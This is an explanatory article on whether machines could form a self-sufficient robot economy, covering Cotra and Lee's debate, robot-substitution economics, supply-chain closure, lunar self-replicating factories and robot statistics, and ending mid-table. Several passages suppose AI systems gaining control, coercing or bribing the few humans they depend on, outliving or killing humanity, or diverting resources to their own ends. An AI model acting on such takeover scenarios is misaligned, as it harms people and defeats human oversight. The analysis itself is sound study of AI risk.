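# Self-sufficient robot economies and whether they could outcompete humans for resources

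## What a self-sufficient robot economy would be

A self-sufficient robot economy is a set of machines, AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and expand itself if all human work stopped. Nobody has built one. Even the most automated mines, power stations and chip factories still depend on people. Economists are interested in the idea because every economy so far has needed human labour, and most people earn their living by selling it. AI risk researchers are interested because machines that didn't need people could keep running after human extinction.

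A simple test for a self-sufficient robot economy is whether, if every human died tomorrow, AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, using only the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed this test in January in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). She meant it to replace "artificial general intelligence", a milestone so loosely defined that people were already arguing over whether AI companies had reached it.

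Just to keep the AI systems running, robots would have to inspect, repair and eventually replace cables, cooling systems and buildings as they wore out. To grow, the AI systems could for a while run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, the machines would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up the buildings and power plants to run them. Over many rounds of growth, they would also have to replace materials they had exhausted, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. In January she thought it was clear that AI systems could not do this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly describes an industrial base that extracts its own materials,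 assembles its own robots and builds its own factories, and so can double many times over without waiting for human workers.

The machines in a self-sufficient robot economy would have to be able to do all the necessary work, but not to do it well. Cotra later named the stages of automation in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, using farming as an example. Farmers have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, "parity" when removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess. A barely self-sufficient economy would have reached adequacy in every sector needed for its own upkeep, but perhaps no higher stage in any of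 them. Nobody would choose to run an economy that way while people were available to help, so the point at which it became possible might go unnoticed. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and no one can tell how replaceable the last few people are.

### Automation, copying and capability

An economy can be very highly automated and still not be self-sufficient. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, disagree about how many people a nearly automated world would need. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with people doing the rest on site. If one step in a Chilean mine needs a human hand, for example, someone has to be at that mine. Adding up such cases, Lee estimates something like tens of millions of people. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be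 enough, perhaps unskilled workers wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces, though she guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions. By either estimate, the economy would not be self-sufficient, because it would stop working if those people died. The number still matters a great deal in practice, because a thousand people are far easier to bribe or coerce than ten million.

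Machines can also depend on people's money. Workers save part of their wages, and those savings help pay for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which automation generates enough resources to pay for its own continued development without workers' savings. Before that point, very fast automation can undermine itself by reducing the wages that finance it.

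Software that copies itself is a much smaller achievement than a self-sufficient robot economy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines self-replication as an AI system creating, with no human help, a separate running copy of itself that can do the same things. The copy keeps running even if someone shuts down the original, which is why governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit counted autonomous replication among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. But the copy runs on a computer that people built, with electricity from a grid that people maintain, so if everyone died, the original and all its copies would stop once the power failed.

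Extremely capable AI would not be enough, because Cotra's test also depends on what is already in place. Her example is a world in which AI systems could run power plants through robots, but people have chosen to keep doing that work. If those people died, the AI systems might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. She thinks such a gap would last no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip makers would have strong reasons to close it. Lee thinks that anything physical takes far longer, and their estimates of the date differ by decades. Cotra also allows that AI systems might gain control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They would need to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone.

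Machines could become able to do without people without people losing land, energy and income, and people could lose these things even if machines still depended on human work. Self-sufficiency depends on production, including mines, chip factories and robot hands, while people's share of resources also depends on prices, property and political power. A few thousand technicians might keep their jobs while other workers' wages no longer bought enough food. People could also be richer than ever in a fully self-sufficient economy if they owned it.

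### A farm with robots

A small farm with invented numbers can illustrate the economics behind that last claim. The farm grows grain on a plot of fixed size. Its inputs, which economists call factors of production, are land and labour. Each extra worker increases the harvest, but by less than the one before, because they all share the same fields.

| Hands at work | Harvest (tonnes a year) | Added by the last pair of hands |
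|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 2 |

A factor's marginal product is the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. With three workers, the marginal product of labour is 6 tonnes, and competition pushes the wage to the same amount, because a landowner who paid more would lose money on the third worker and one who paid less would lose that worker to a neighbour. Wages total 18 of the 24 tonnes produced, so the labour share, the part of all income that goes to people for their work, is 75 percent. The landowner receives the other 6 tonnes as rent, the income from a factor whose supply nobody can increase. If a person needs 3 tonnes a year to stay alive, the wage is twice this subsistence level.

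Now someone invents a robot that does everything a farmhand does, equally well. The robot is a perfect substitute for a worker, meaning that one robot replaces one person however many robots are already in the field. Its upkeep, including what the owner sets aside to replace it, costs 2 tonnes a year (ignoring interest for simplicity). Land is still a fixed factor, but labour has in effect become reproducible, since anybody who wants more of it can build more robots. The landowner adds robots for as long as they cover their cost and stops at five workers, three people and two robots, where the fifth adds only the 2 tonnes it costs. Since a robot does the same job for 2 tonnes, nobody will now pay a person more than that.

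The harvest has risen from 24 tonnes to 30. Total wages have fallen from 18 tonnes to 6, so labour's share of the harvest has dropped from 75 percent to 20, and each worker earns less than it takes to stay alive. The robots' upkeep takes 4 tonnes, and rent has risen from 6 tonnes to 20.

Almost all of this depends on the robot being a perfect substitute for human workers, which machines have not been for most of industrial history. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with hammers and hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so adding hammers makes hands scarcer relative to hammers and better paid. Trammell argues that this is why the share of income going to the owners of capital (machines, buildings and the like) has stayed between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries. If the farm robot could do every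 job except one, and the harvest depended on that one, more robots would raise the wage of whoever could do it. Trammell expects this pattern to end once machines can do everything, with the owners' share of income rising towards 100 percent.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, writes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the bottleneck before industrialisation. Human labour was reproducible, because populations grew until the land could feed no more people. Industrialisation made machines reproducible and left labour as the bottleneck, and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold. AI and robots that could replace people in all work would make labour reproducible again, this time by manufacture. People would own and accumulate these machines as they do tractors, but the machines would do the work of a labourer.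 *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls them "synthetic labor".

### Who collects the rent

Whether the three farmhands are better or worse off depends on who gets the 20 tonnes of rent.

If they own the farm in equal parts, they have gained, because each used to receive 8 tonnes, 6 in wages and 2 in rent, and now receives about 8.7. Each could hand over the work to another robot and still live on 6.7 tonnes, more than twice subsistence. Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, made this argument in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published in IZA World of Labor in 2015. If a robot takes your job and earns exactly what you earned, you keep your income and gain your time if you own it, but if somebody else does, they collect your old salary while you look for worse-paid work. Freeman proposed that workers own a substantial part of the machines that replace them.

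If one landowner or a state owns the farm, that owner takes 20 tonnes and the workers get 2 each when they need 3. They survive only if the owner supports them, the rent is taxed on their behalf, or the owner will pay extra for something only a person can provide. Share ownership in America is already closer to this than to Freeman's remedy. By Trammell's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022 some 42 percent owned no shares, directly or indirectly. Under state ownership, whoever runs the state would decide whether to support the workers, which might be better or worse for them than a private landlord.

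The remaining possibility is that the machines hold the farm for ends of their own, spending the rent on more robots or more land, and none of it feeds people. As Korinek (2018) pointed out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a machine can absorb resources without consciousness or a soul; it is enough that its earnings go back into machines. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots entering the workforce as legal persons, promising their earnings to charity, and ending up as the world's main producers and consumers, with people a minority of customers and voters. The economic model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) needs no such legal change. Firms that seek only profit use AI to make and promote more AI, and machines programmed to tilt production towards machines can crowd out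 those that serve efficient production, especially where nobody can see clearly how the AI systems work. Neither is evidence that this will happen, though the model at least starts from ordinary business motives.

Who owns the robots determines who receives their earnings but has little effect on human wages. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, considered robots as slaves, as free minds that rent their bodies, and as free minds in debt, and argued that human wages would move in much the same way in every case. A farmhand without land would therefore be equally unable to live on wages whether a human or robots owned the land. A human landlord might support the farmhand, though, through taxes or out of conscience or a liking for human company.

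### Where the question came from

The worry that machines could replace workers goes back at least to the economist David Ricardo in 1821. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, put it into a standard model of economic growth. The fuller text, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes total labour as L = H + U, where H is the work of people and U is the work of machines that, like the farm robot, are perfect substitutes for them. While such machines are too expensive to build, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, human and machine workers must earn the same, so wages fall with the price of computers, possibly below what a person can live on. With parameters Hanson considered conservative, annual growth in world output jumps from 4.3 percent to 45 percent. Human income could still grow quickly if people kept a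 constant fraction of the capital. The model's assumptions favour machines, because factories can build them instantly and they never wear out.

Hanson asked how machine workers would affect growth and wages. Twenty years later, in slides for a 2018 conference, Korinek asked, "Does a functioning economy even need humans?" He described both people and machines as entities that use up resources to maintain and multiply themselves and supply work in return. People need food, as he put it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, and machines need electricity. In that framework, an economy of machines alone is feasible, and the danger to people comes from the scarcity of things that neither they nor the machines can make more of.

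## How machines could make everything they need

A machine economy could keep going without people only if it made everything it used up. Robots would have to mine the ore and refine the metal for the chips, motors and power plants that the next robots needed. Machines already do most of the heavy work along that chain, but at each step people still do something that robots would have to take over.

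### From the mine back to the mine

A robot's supply chain begins with rock, which is mined for iron, copper, aluminium, silicon and small amounts of rarer metals, such as the neodymium in the robot's magnets. People find the deposits, plan the pits, place the explosives and replace the worn steel linings of the mills that grind the ore.

Refineries turn the ore into metal, but silicon takes more steps. A furnace uses carbon to strip the oxygen out of quartz, a chemical plant turns the crude silicon into a gas and distils it, and a crystal grower melts the purified silicon and pulls out one large crystal, which saws cut into wafers. The melt sits in a crucible of exceptionally pure quartz that usually cracks as it cools, so a machine economy would need the specialised quartz mines that Cotra mentions, even though most of their quartz never ends up in a chip. Workers at these plants sample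 the melts, reline the furnaces and stop leaks of flammable or poisonous gases.

A chip plant, or fab, takes each wafer through hundreds of steps that print, coat and etch patterns far too small to see. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work there. Fabs still need people on the night shift because machines sometimes break, and fixing one takes someone who knows that machine. The fab's tools come from other factories, which in turn get their tools from others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said people rarely discuss how hard it would be for AI systems to automate this whole supply chain, back to the raw materials.

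Motor factories wind copper wire around steel cores, fit the magnets and press in the bearings. Sensor makers package tiny chips with lenses or pressure pads. People thread limp cables through joints, push in connectors and check by feel that they are seated. Assembling the robot involves the same fiddly jobs.

All of this runs on electricity. People dig the foundations of power plants, wire them up, inspect the turbines and repair the power lines after storms. Ships, trains and trucks carry ore, wafers and parts between steps, and a self-driving truck still needs someone to unload it. Machines at every step need repair, and the repair robots would break down too. Mines would also have to supply the metal for spare parts.

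The supply chain also includes thousands of secondary products, such as lubricants, seals, filters and solvents. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that the chips and power that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, and that companies may have less reason to automate production of an obscure component than a chip fab. Cotra would like someone to map how many people, machines and power plants today's AI systems depend on, starting with how automated the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC is. Without such a map, any estimate of how close machines are to making everything they need, including hers, is partly guesswork.

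### Closure and surplus

Closure is the share of what a production system uses that it can make itself. A system with complete closure takes only raw materials and natural energy, such as sunlight, from outside. It could still run down if making its products used up more than it produced.

Economists check for this with an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Wassily Leontief estimated such tables for real economies in the 1940s. Here is one for an invented economy with two industries.

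| Used up | To make one machine | To make one unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose this economy makes 100 machines and 100 units of energy in a year. The machine industry uses up 30 machines and 40 units of energy, and the energy industry uses up 20 machines and 10 units of energy. Together they use up 50 of each, leaving 50 of each for expansion.

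Some other proportions would work too. If the economy makes *x* machines and *y* units of energy, it has machines to spare when 0.7*x* is more than 0.2*y*, and energy to spare when 0.9*y* is more than 0.4*x*. Both are true when it makes between about 0.44 and 3.5 units of energy per machine. Such a range exists only if 0.7 × 0.9 (0.63) is greater than 0.2 × 0.4 (0.08), as it is here. This is the Hawkins-Simon condition, named after David Hawkins and Herbert Simon, for two industries that each use up less than one unit of their own product per unit made. With more industries, the same kind of test has to hold for the first industry, the first two together, the first three, and so on until all are included.

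If a unit of energy took 1.6 machines to make instead of 0.2, the second product would be 0.64 and the economy would fail the test. Each industry could still cover its own direct use, but no mix of the two industries would leave a surplus of both machines and energy, and the economy would run down.

Suppose that every machine also needs a control chip that neither industry can make, and that a ship brings 50 of these chips a year. The economy can then finish at most 50 machines a year, however much energy and metal it has. If it also makes 50 units of energy, it has a surplus of 25 machines. It could otherwise use this surplus to make a larger one the next year, but the chip limit keeps the surplus at 25. If the ship stops coming, production ends when the stored chips run out. Because the chips might weigh almost nothing, a system could make 99 percent of its own mass and still depend entirely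 on the ship.

In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, addresses the same problem for human settlements in space. To find how long a settlement can last without imports, Turyshev takes the usable stock of an item, subtracts the minimum the settlement needs, and divides the result by the yearly shortfall. A settlement that has 500 sensors, needs at least 100 to work and loses 80 more a year than it makes has five years before it runs short of them. Extra steel cannot make up for missing sensors, so the first indispensable item to run short determines how long the whole settlement can last.

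Making replacement equipment on site also takes more power, raising average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts in Turyshev's case of 1,000 residents. In a separate case, a pilot plant that makes 100 tonnes a year cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but still needs imported inputs. When Turyshev counts the equipment that wears out, a settlement with 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year takes about 13 years to reach its planned size instead of 9, and one with 1,000 tonnes a year never reaches it.

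The input-output table leaves out human labour, which every industry now uses. Cotra's "adequacy" is the stage at which machines alone could barely produce something, so an industry that reaches it could run without human labour. Adequacy in each industry separately would not quite be enough, because clumsy robots might use up so many spare parts and so much power that the industries together left no surplus.

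### Factories for the Moon

Engineers have mostly studied closure for the Moon, where any part a factory can't make must be launched from Earth. In a 1980 study held by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education, one team designed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). NASA's abstract of the team's chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as automated, reprogrammable and remotely controlled. People on Earth would therefore still have made some of its decisions, even if it had made all its own parts.

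The design was a disc that grew outwards from a "seed" sent from Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, describes its two identical halves, each with three sections. One extracted elements from lunar soil, another turned them into parts, tools and electronics, and the third assembled the parts into machines. The designers treated making electronics as separate from making ordinary parts, and estimated that the equipment for it would weigh about 7 tonnes and draw some 20 kilowatts. They argued that the factory could get all the materials it needed, but did not know how small a fully autonomous one could be.

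Between 1978 and 1980 the Space Studies Institute, founded by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, ran workshops on partially self-replicating lunar factories. These would have weighed between 15 and 107 tons and doubled every 90 days, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Earlier studies had concluded that 90 to 96 percent of a factory's mass could come from lunar sources, but the factory would stop growing without the other 4 to 10 percent.

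Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent years working on that remainder. He argued in *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016) that the critical issue is nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information. The factory must make every part of itself and every tool that makes those parts. But the first versions might get their electronics, sensors and actuators (motors and other devices that move a machine) from Earth as "vitamins", according to Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement*. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery hopes to eventually 3D-print the actuators and electronics, so that a general-purpose factory could copy itself.

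In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) thinks that a Magnox reactor, an early British type of nuclear reactor, could be built from lunar materials to supply energy. He describes self-replication as a near-term technology. He is more doubtful about information, because he thinks language models lack the contact with the physical world that a self-replicating machine would need. These are proposals by someone who wants to build such machines, and nobody has yet shown one that makes its own electronics, motors and sensors from raw soil.

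The lunar studies still suggest that light, complicated parts are harder to make than bulk materials. On Earth, factories already make all those parts, and the world economy as a whole imports almost nothing but sunlight. Robots would therefore need to replace the people who work in existing industry, but they would not need to fit all of industry into one small seed factory.

### Births and deaths of robots

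Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) work out how much robots would have to contribute to making more robots before their numbers could grow that way. Their paper, *When will androids outnumber humans?*, uses a population model of the kind demographers use for people. It counts only general-purpose humanoid robots as androids, which excludes robot arms, driverless trucks and software.

In their model, each working android adds to the production of new ones at a yearly rate *r*, and androids wear out or become obsolete at a yearly rate *d*, so the average service life is 1/*d* years. The contribution of each android may also change as their number *a*, in billions, increases. A feedback parameter *K* captures this. It is positive if a larger stock makes each android more productive, for instance through better-organized factories, and negative if crowding or shortages make each one less productive.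 The stock then changes at the rate *a* × (*r* × e^(*Ka*) − *d*). It grows by this route when production exceeds losses, which is when

P = (*r*/*d*) × e^(*Ka*)

is greater than 1. P is the number of successors an android helps to make over its service life, much like the number of daughters per woman in demography. If androids last ten years and each contributes 0.13 new ones a year, P starts at 1.3 and their numbers increase. If each contributes only 0.08, P is 0.8, and without factories that people run, the androids would gradually disappear.

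Zaccone and colleagues sort the possibilities into four regimes.

| Regime | Where new androids come from | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Externally manufactured | Almost entirely from industry that people organize | Grows only as long as that industry builds them |
| Android-assisted | Androids contribute noticeably, but less than conventional industry | Grows faster, but still depends on people |
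| Self-sustaining but saturated | Androids more than replace themselves, but less easily as numbers rise | Levels off where P falls to 1 |
| Self-amplifying | Each android contributes as much as before, or more, as numbers rise | Grows until something outside the model stops it |

If P started at 1.3 and *K* were −0.1, for example, the stock would level off at about 2.6 billion. If *K* were positive, androids that could not replace themselves while scarce might do so once there were enough of them. With P starting at 0.9 and *K* at 0.05, a stock smaller than about 2.1 billion would shrink, and a larger one would grow at an increasing rate.

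Only androids of the first regime exist, so no one has measured *r* or *K*. Zaccone and colleagues fitted the human-run part of their model to a demographer's rough estimate of 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a Morgan Stanley projection of a billion in 2050. For the years between, they scaled up Morgan Stanley's forecast for the United States. Their equation fits this path better than four simpler equations do, but the path is itself a forecast, so the fit is little evidence of what will happen. The human population figures come from the United Nations' 2024 projections, and the model assumes that androids don't affect human births and deaths.

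If human-run production continues, there would be about 4 billion androids and 10.2 billion people in 2100. For androids to match the number of people by then, their own production would have to add a further 3 percent a year net from 2050, with no feedback. With a ten-year service life, that is the P of 1.3 in the example above. Zaccone and colleagues also ran 4,096 combinations of assumptions in which only androids make androids once they start to do so. The median P needed for equal numbers by 2100 was about 2.1, and 95 percent of the results were between 1.2 and 3.4. Service life affected the results most, and the number of androids in 2025 hardly affected them. For androids to match the number of people by 2050, their stock would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year for 25 years.

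Zaccone and colleagues call the threshold at P = 1 their most robust result. It is true but not very surprising, since any population grows when births exceed deaths. Crossing it also wouldn't make people unnecessary, because androids could do enough of the assembly work to bring P above 1 while people still ran the fabs. As they acknowledge, full autonomy would require machines to run several linked supply chains without people, including mining, energy and chips, which the model combines into *r*. Robot arms, driverless trucks and automated fabs might even do this with hardly any androids. The useful part of the model is that it identifies two things to measure, how long robots last and how much of the work of making robots is done by other robots.

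### Ten years or fifty

In January Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and that it was more likely than not within ten. In her 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of it happening that year at 2.5 percent. She kept her ten-year estimate in her debate with Lee, whose median is 50 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

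Lee starts from how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunches around George Mason University at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but that hasn't happened. He suspects the causes were reliability, the human labour of maintaining the robots and thin profit margins. Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99 percent of situations correctly a decade ago, but predicting how long they would take to reach 99.99 percent proved very hard. Even if a humanoid prototype could do what a person does, Lee would allow another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

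Cotra reads the history of driverless cars differently. The cars existed long before their software was good enough, and she thinks humanoid robots are in the same position. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, so good software would have bodies to run. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but doubts that it has started for robots capable enough to matter. His examples also come from products that human engineers developed for modest profits, whereas Cotra expects far more capable AI systems to do much of the engineering, with the chip industry paying for it. If she is wrong about that, Lee's cases are a good guide to the pace of robot development.

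They disagree about hands as well. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. According to Collier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that we do not yet have the sensors to collect the data from which robots could learn such skills. One reply is that a robot's touch need not work like ours. Driverless cars make up for the limits of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Lee himself offers another reply, that people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would help with many tasks, but the redesign would have to come first. Cotra wants to know whether a company could build an excellent hand today for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which tends to fall with experience, but if not,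 there is a gap in knowledge and her date is less secure.

Durability seems to me the harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is no use to a business. In Lee's view, an AI system that needed only a thousand bodies could keep replacing them after weekly breakdowns, but one that needed millions could not. The surplus test leads to the same conclusion without considering profit. If a robot lasted only a week, it would have to help make more than one replacement in that week, on top of its other work. Smarter software could diagnose the fault and design a better motor, but factories would still have to make the motors and fit them.

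Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that AI systems may have learned these skills by then, because automating the work would be profitable, and that they may also be good enough at learning from textbooks and experiments to work out the rest by trial and error.

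Lee questions how profitable automating a fab would be, since replacing the staff would save their salaries but might not make the fab run much faster. Collier and Cotra reply that the gain would come from building more fabs, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make and American plants struggle to find trained people. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable, but thinks the shortage may be one of unwritten expertise, which is hard to automate. I find Cotra's first answer more convincing than the second, at least for the big fabs. Trial and error is slow in a plant where a batch of wafers goes through hundreds of steps, and there might be no time for it if the power failed in the meantime.

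The work outside the fabs is scattered, and includes logging, mining, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and wriggling through crawl spaces to connect them. Because of jobs like these, Lee estimates that a nearly closed system would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over many such tasks at once. Early software did arithmetic and chess with methods specific to each, but language models learned coding, essay writing and history questions together, by training on a very broad range of examples. She expects the same to happen with physical work. The comparison is reasonable, but language models got their examples from the internet, which has no equivalent for physical work such as connecting cables in crawl spaces.

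Lee and Cotra disagree less about a weaker milestone. Lee agrees that an AI system could in theory run a society through the cameras and earpieces Cotra imagines, and that this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply. He hopes people would refuse to live like that.

AI systems might also avoid relying on robots by developing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee points out that an aeroplane is in some respects far more sophisticated than a bird, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch with a bird's energy efficiency. Steel and plastic may have similar limits compared with a hand that heals itself. Cotra suggests that AI systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had self-copying biological machines. In January she imagined that AI systems might eventually run inside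 something like bacteria, which would replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Tiny self-copying machines are physically possible, since bacteria exist, but that doesn't mean anyone could soon design one to do the work of a chip factory. Lee thinks that enough clever AI would probably find some such route, but that it could take decades. He and Cotra differ most on how quickly systems much smarter than people could invent new technology.

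Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if robots developed faster or slower than they expect over the next two or three years. Lee would watch humanoids in particular, including how many there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He expects specialised machines with human helpers to stay cheaper, so he would conclude that he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the AI supply chain as progress, and would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

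### Past adequacy

Machines can contribute a great deal to a sector before it reaches adequacy. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and other machinery, yet farming has not reached adequacy. The losses from removing the machines and from removing the people need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive.

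She expects AI research and AI production to set the pace. AI production covers chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment, power plants and everything else that goes into building and running AI systems. She thinks research is close to adequacy and may just have reached it, though agents left to do it alone today would probably get stuck within weeks. She guesses that it will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity (where losing the AI systems would hurt more than losing the people) a couple of years after that, and supremacy (where removing the people would speed things up) within another year. She expects the resulting AI systems to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip making, from a tiny fraction of the data that current ones need.

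From there, she writes, getting AI production to adequacy and beyond would mainly mean installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots and other equipment for it to operate. She told 80,000 Hours that this might take a year or two after AI systems beat the best human experts at any task that can be done remotely on a computer, which she thinks will probably happen in the early 2030s. Lee thinks making the robots takes 10 to 20 years, even after someone has a working prototype. So Cotra could be right about the order of events but wrong about the dates by a decade or two.

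AI supremacy in production would require far more than self-sufficiency. Machines would need such a wide range of physical skills that people would be worse than useless at any task with a result an outsider could measure, such as mining ore or launching something into space. Human work would no longer be worth the cost of feeding the workers or the trouble of dealing with them.

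## How far physical work has been automated

In the most modern plants, machines do most of the lifting, welding, digging and hauling, while people set them up, load them with materials, clear their jams and repair them. Few of the sectors a machine economy would need could run for long without those people. The sectors vary widely in how long they would last and how many people they need to keep going.

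### Factory robots

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm, bolted to the floor, that repeats a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts them every year. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories had 5 million in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. That was 9 percent, or about 420,000, more than the 4,664,000 in IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). Factories installed over 600,000 new robots in 2025, and the rest of these made up for old ones that dropped out of the count.

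All of the growth in robot installations in 2025 came from China. Factories there installed 295,000 of the world's 542,000 new robots in 2024, according to China Daily (2025). In 2025 they installed 354,000, or 59 percent of the total. That leaves about 247,000 for the rest of the world in each year. American factories bought 12 percent more robots in 2025, but installations fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany.

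South Korea has more robots per manufacturing worker than any other country, but people in its factories still outnumber robots by about nine to one. It has 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 469 in Germany, 323 in the United States, 193 in China and a world average of 152, according to IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). How fast these ratios are rising is less clear. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) put the world average at 132 a year earlier, but it put South Korea at 1,220. South Korea is unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of its robots in a year when it installed 30,000 more, so the employment figures used to calculate the ratio have probably changed. Germany went from 449 to 469 and the United States from 307 to 323, according to Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della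 media UE*, which suggests growth of about 5 percent a year in rich countries.

Most of the robots do simple tasks. About 59 percent of new ones move materials or load other machines, and 16 percent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks the limit has been control. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost.

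People therefore do whatever the program leaves out. Engineers write and test it, operators put parts where the arm expects to find them, and technicians change grippers and replace worn gearboxes. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee gave the example of a simple robot that can do 90 percent of a task if somebody sets a box of parts next to it. Paying that person costs less than buying a robot that can walk over and fetch the box.

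In China, robots are spreading quickly in the industries that make machines. The metal and machinery industry installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44 percent, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Carmakers installed about as many, and electronics plants, the largest users, installed 96,400.

### Factories without line workers

A few factories run with nobody on the production line. Manufacturers call them lights-out or dark factories because no one there needs the lights. The Japanese company Fanuc has had robots assembling robots near Mount Fuji since 2001, and reporters wrote in the early 2000s that the plant could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said in 2024 that its new phone factory in Beijing could run around the clock without line workers and make 10 million phones a year. The 30-day and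 10-million-phone figures both come from the companies. Nobody has a good count of dark factories or of how fast they are spreading, since companies use the term for anything from one unattended group of machine tools to a whole building.

These plants work because their designers removed most surprises. They make the same few products for months, from parts that arrive in known positions. Technicians still repair the machines, inspectors check samples, and engineers rebuild the line for the next model. The bearings, castings and chips come from other factories, where people work on the lines.

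Two humanoid makers, Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI, plan production lines on which robots would help build more robots, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). For now, humanoids contribute almost nothing to making more humanoids, so *r* in Zaccone and colleagues' model is close to zero.

### Humanoid robots

A humanoid that worked well could take over the jobs around the fixed arms without a factory redesign. Sales are rising very fast from almost nothing, though market researchers disagree about the numbers. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts only robots taller than 140 cm intended for commercial work, leaving out research and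 entertainment. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026, including one from a Chinese industry alliance and one from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | about 7,000 | Full-size, for commercial work |
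| Omdia | 2025 | about 13,000 | All shipments |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | about 16,000 | All installations |
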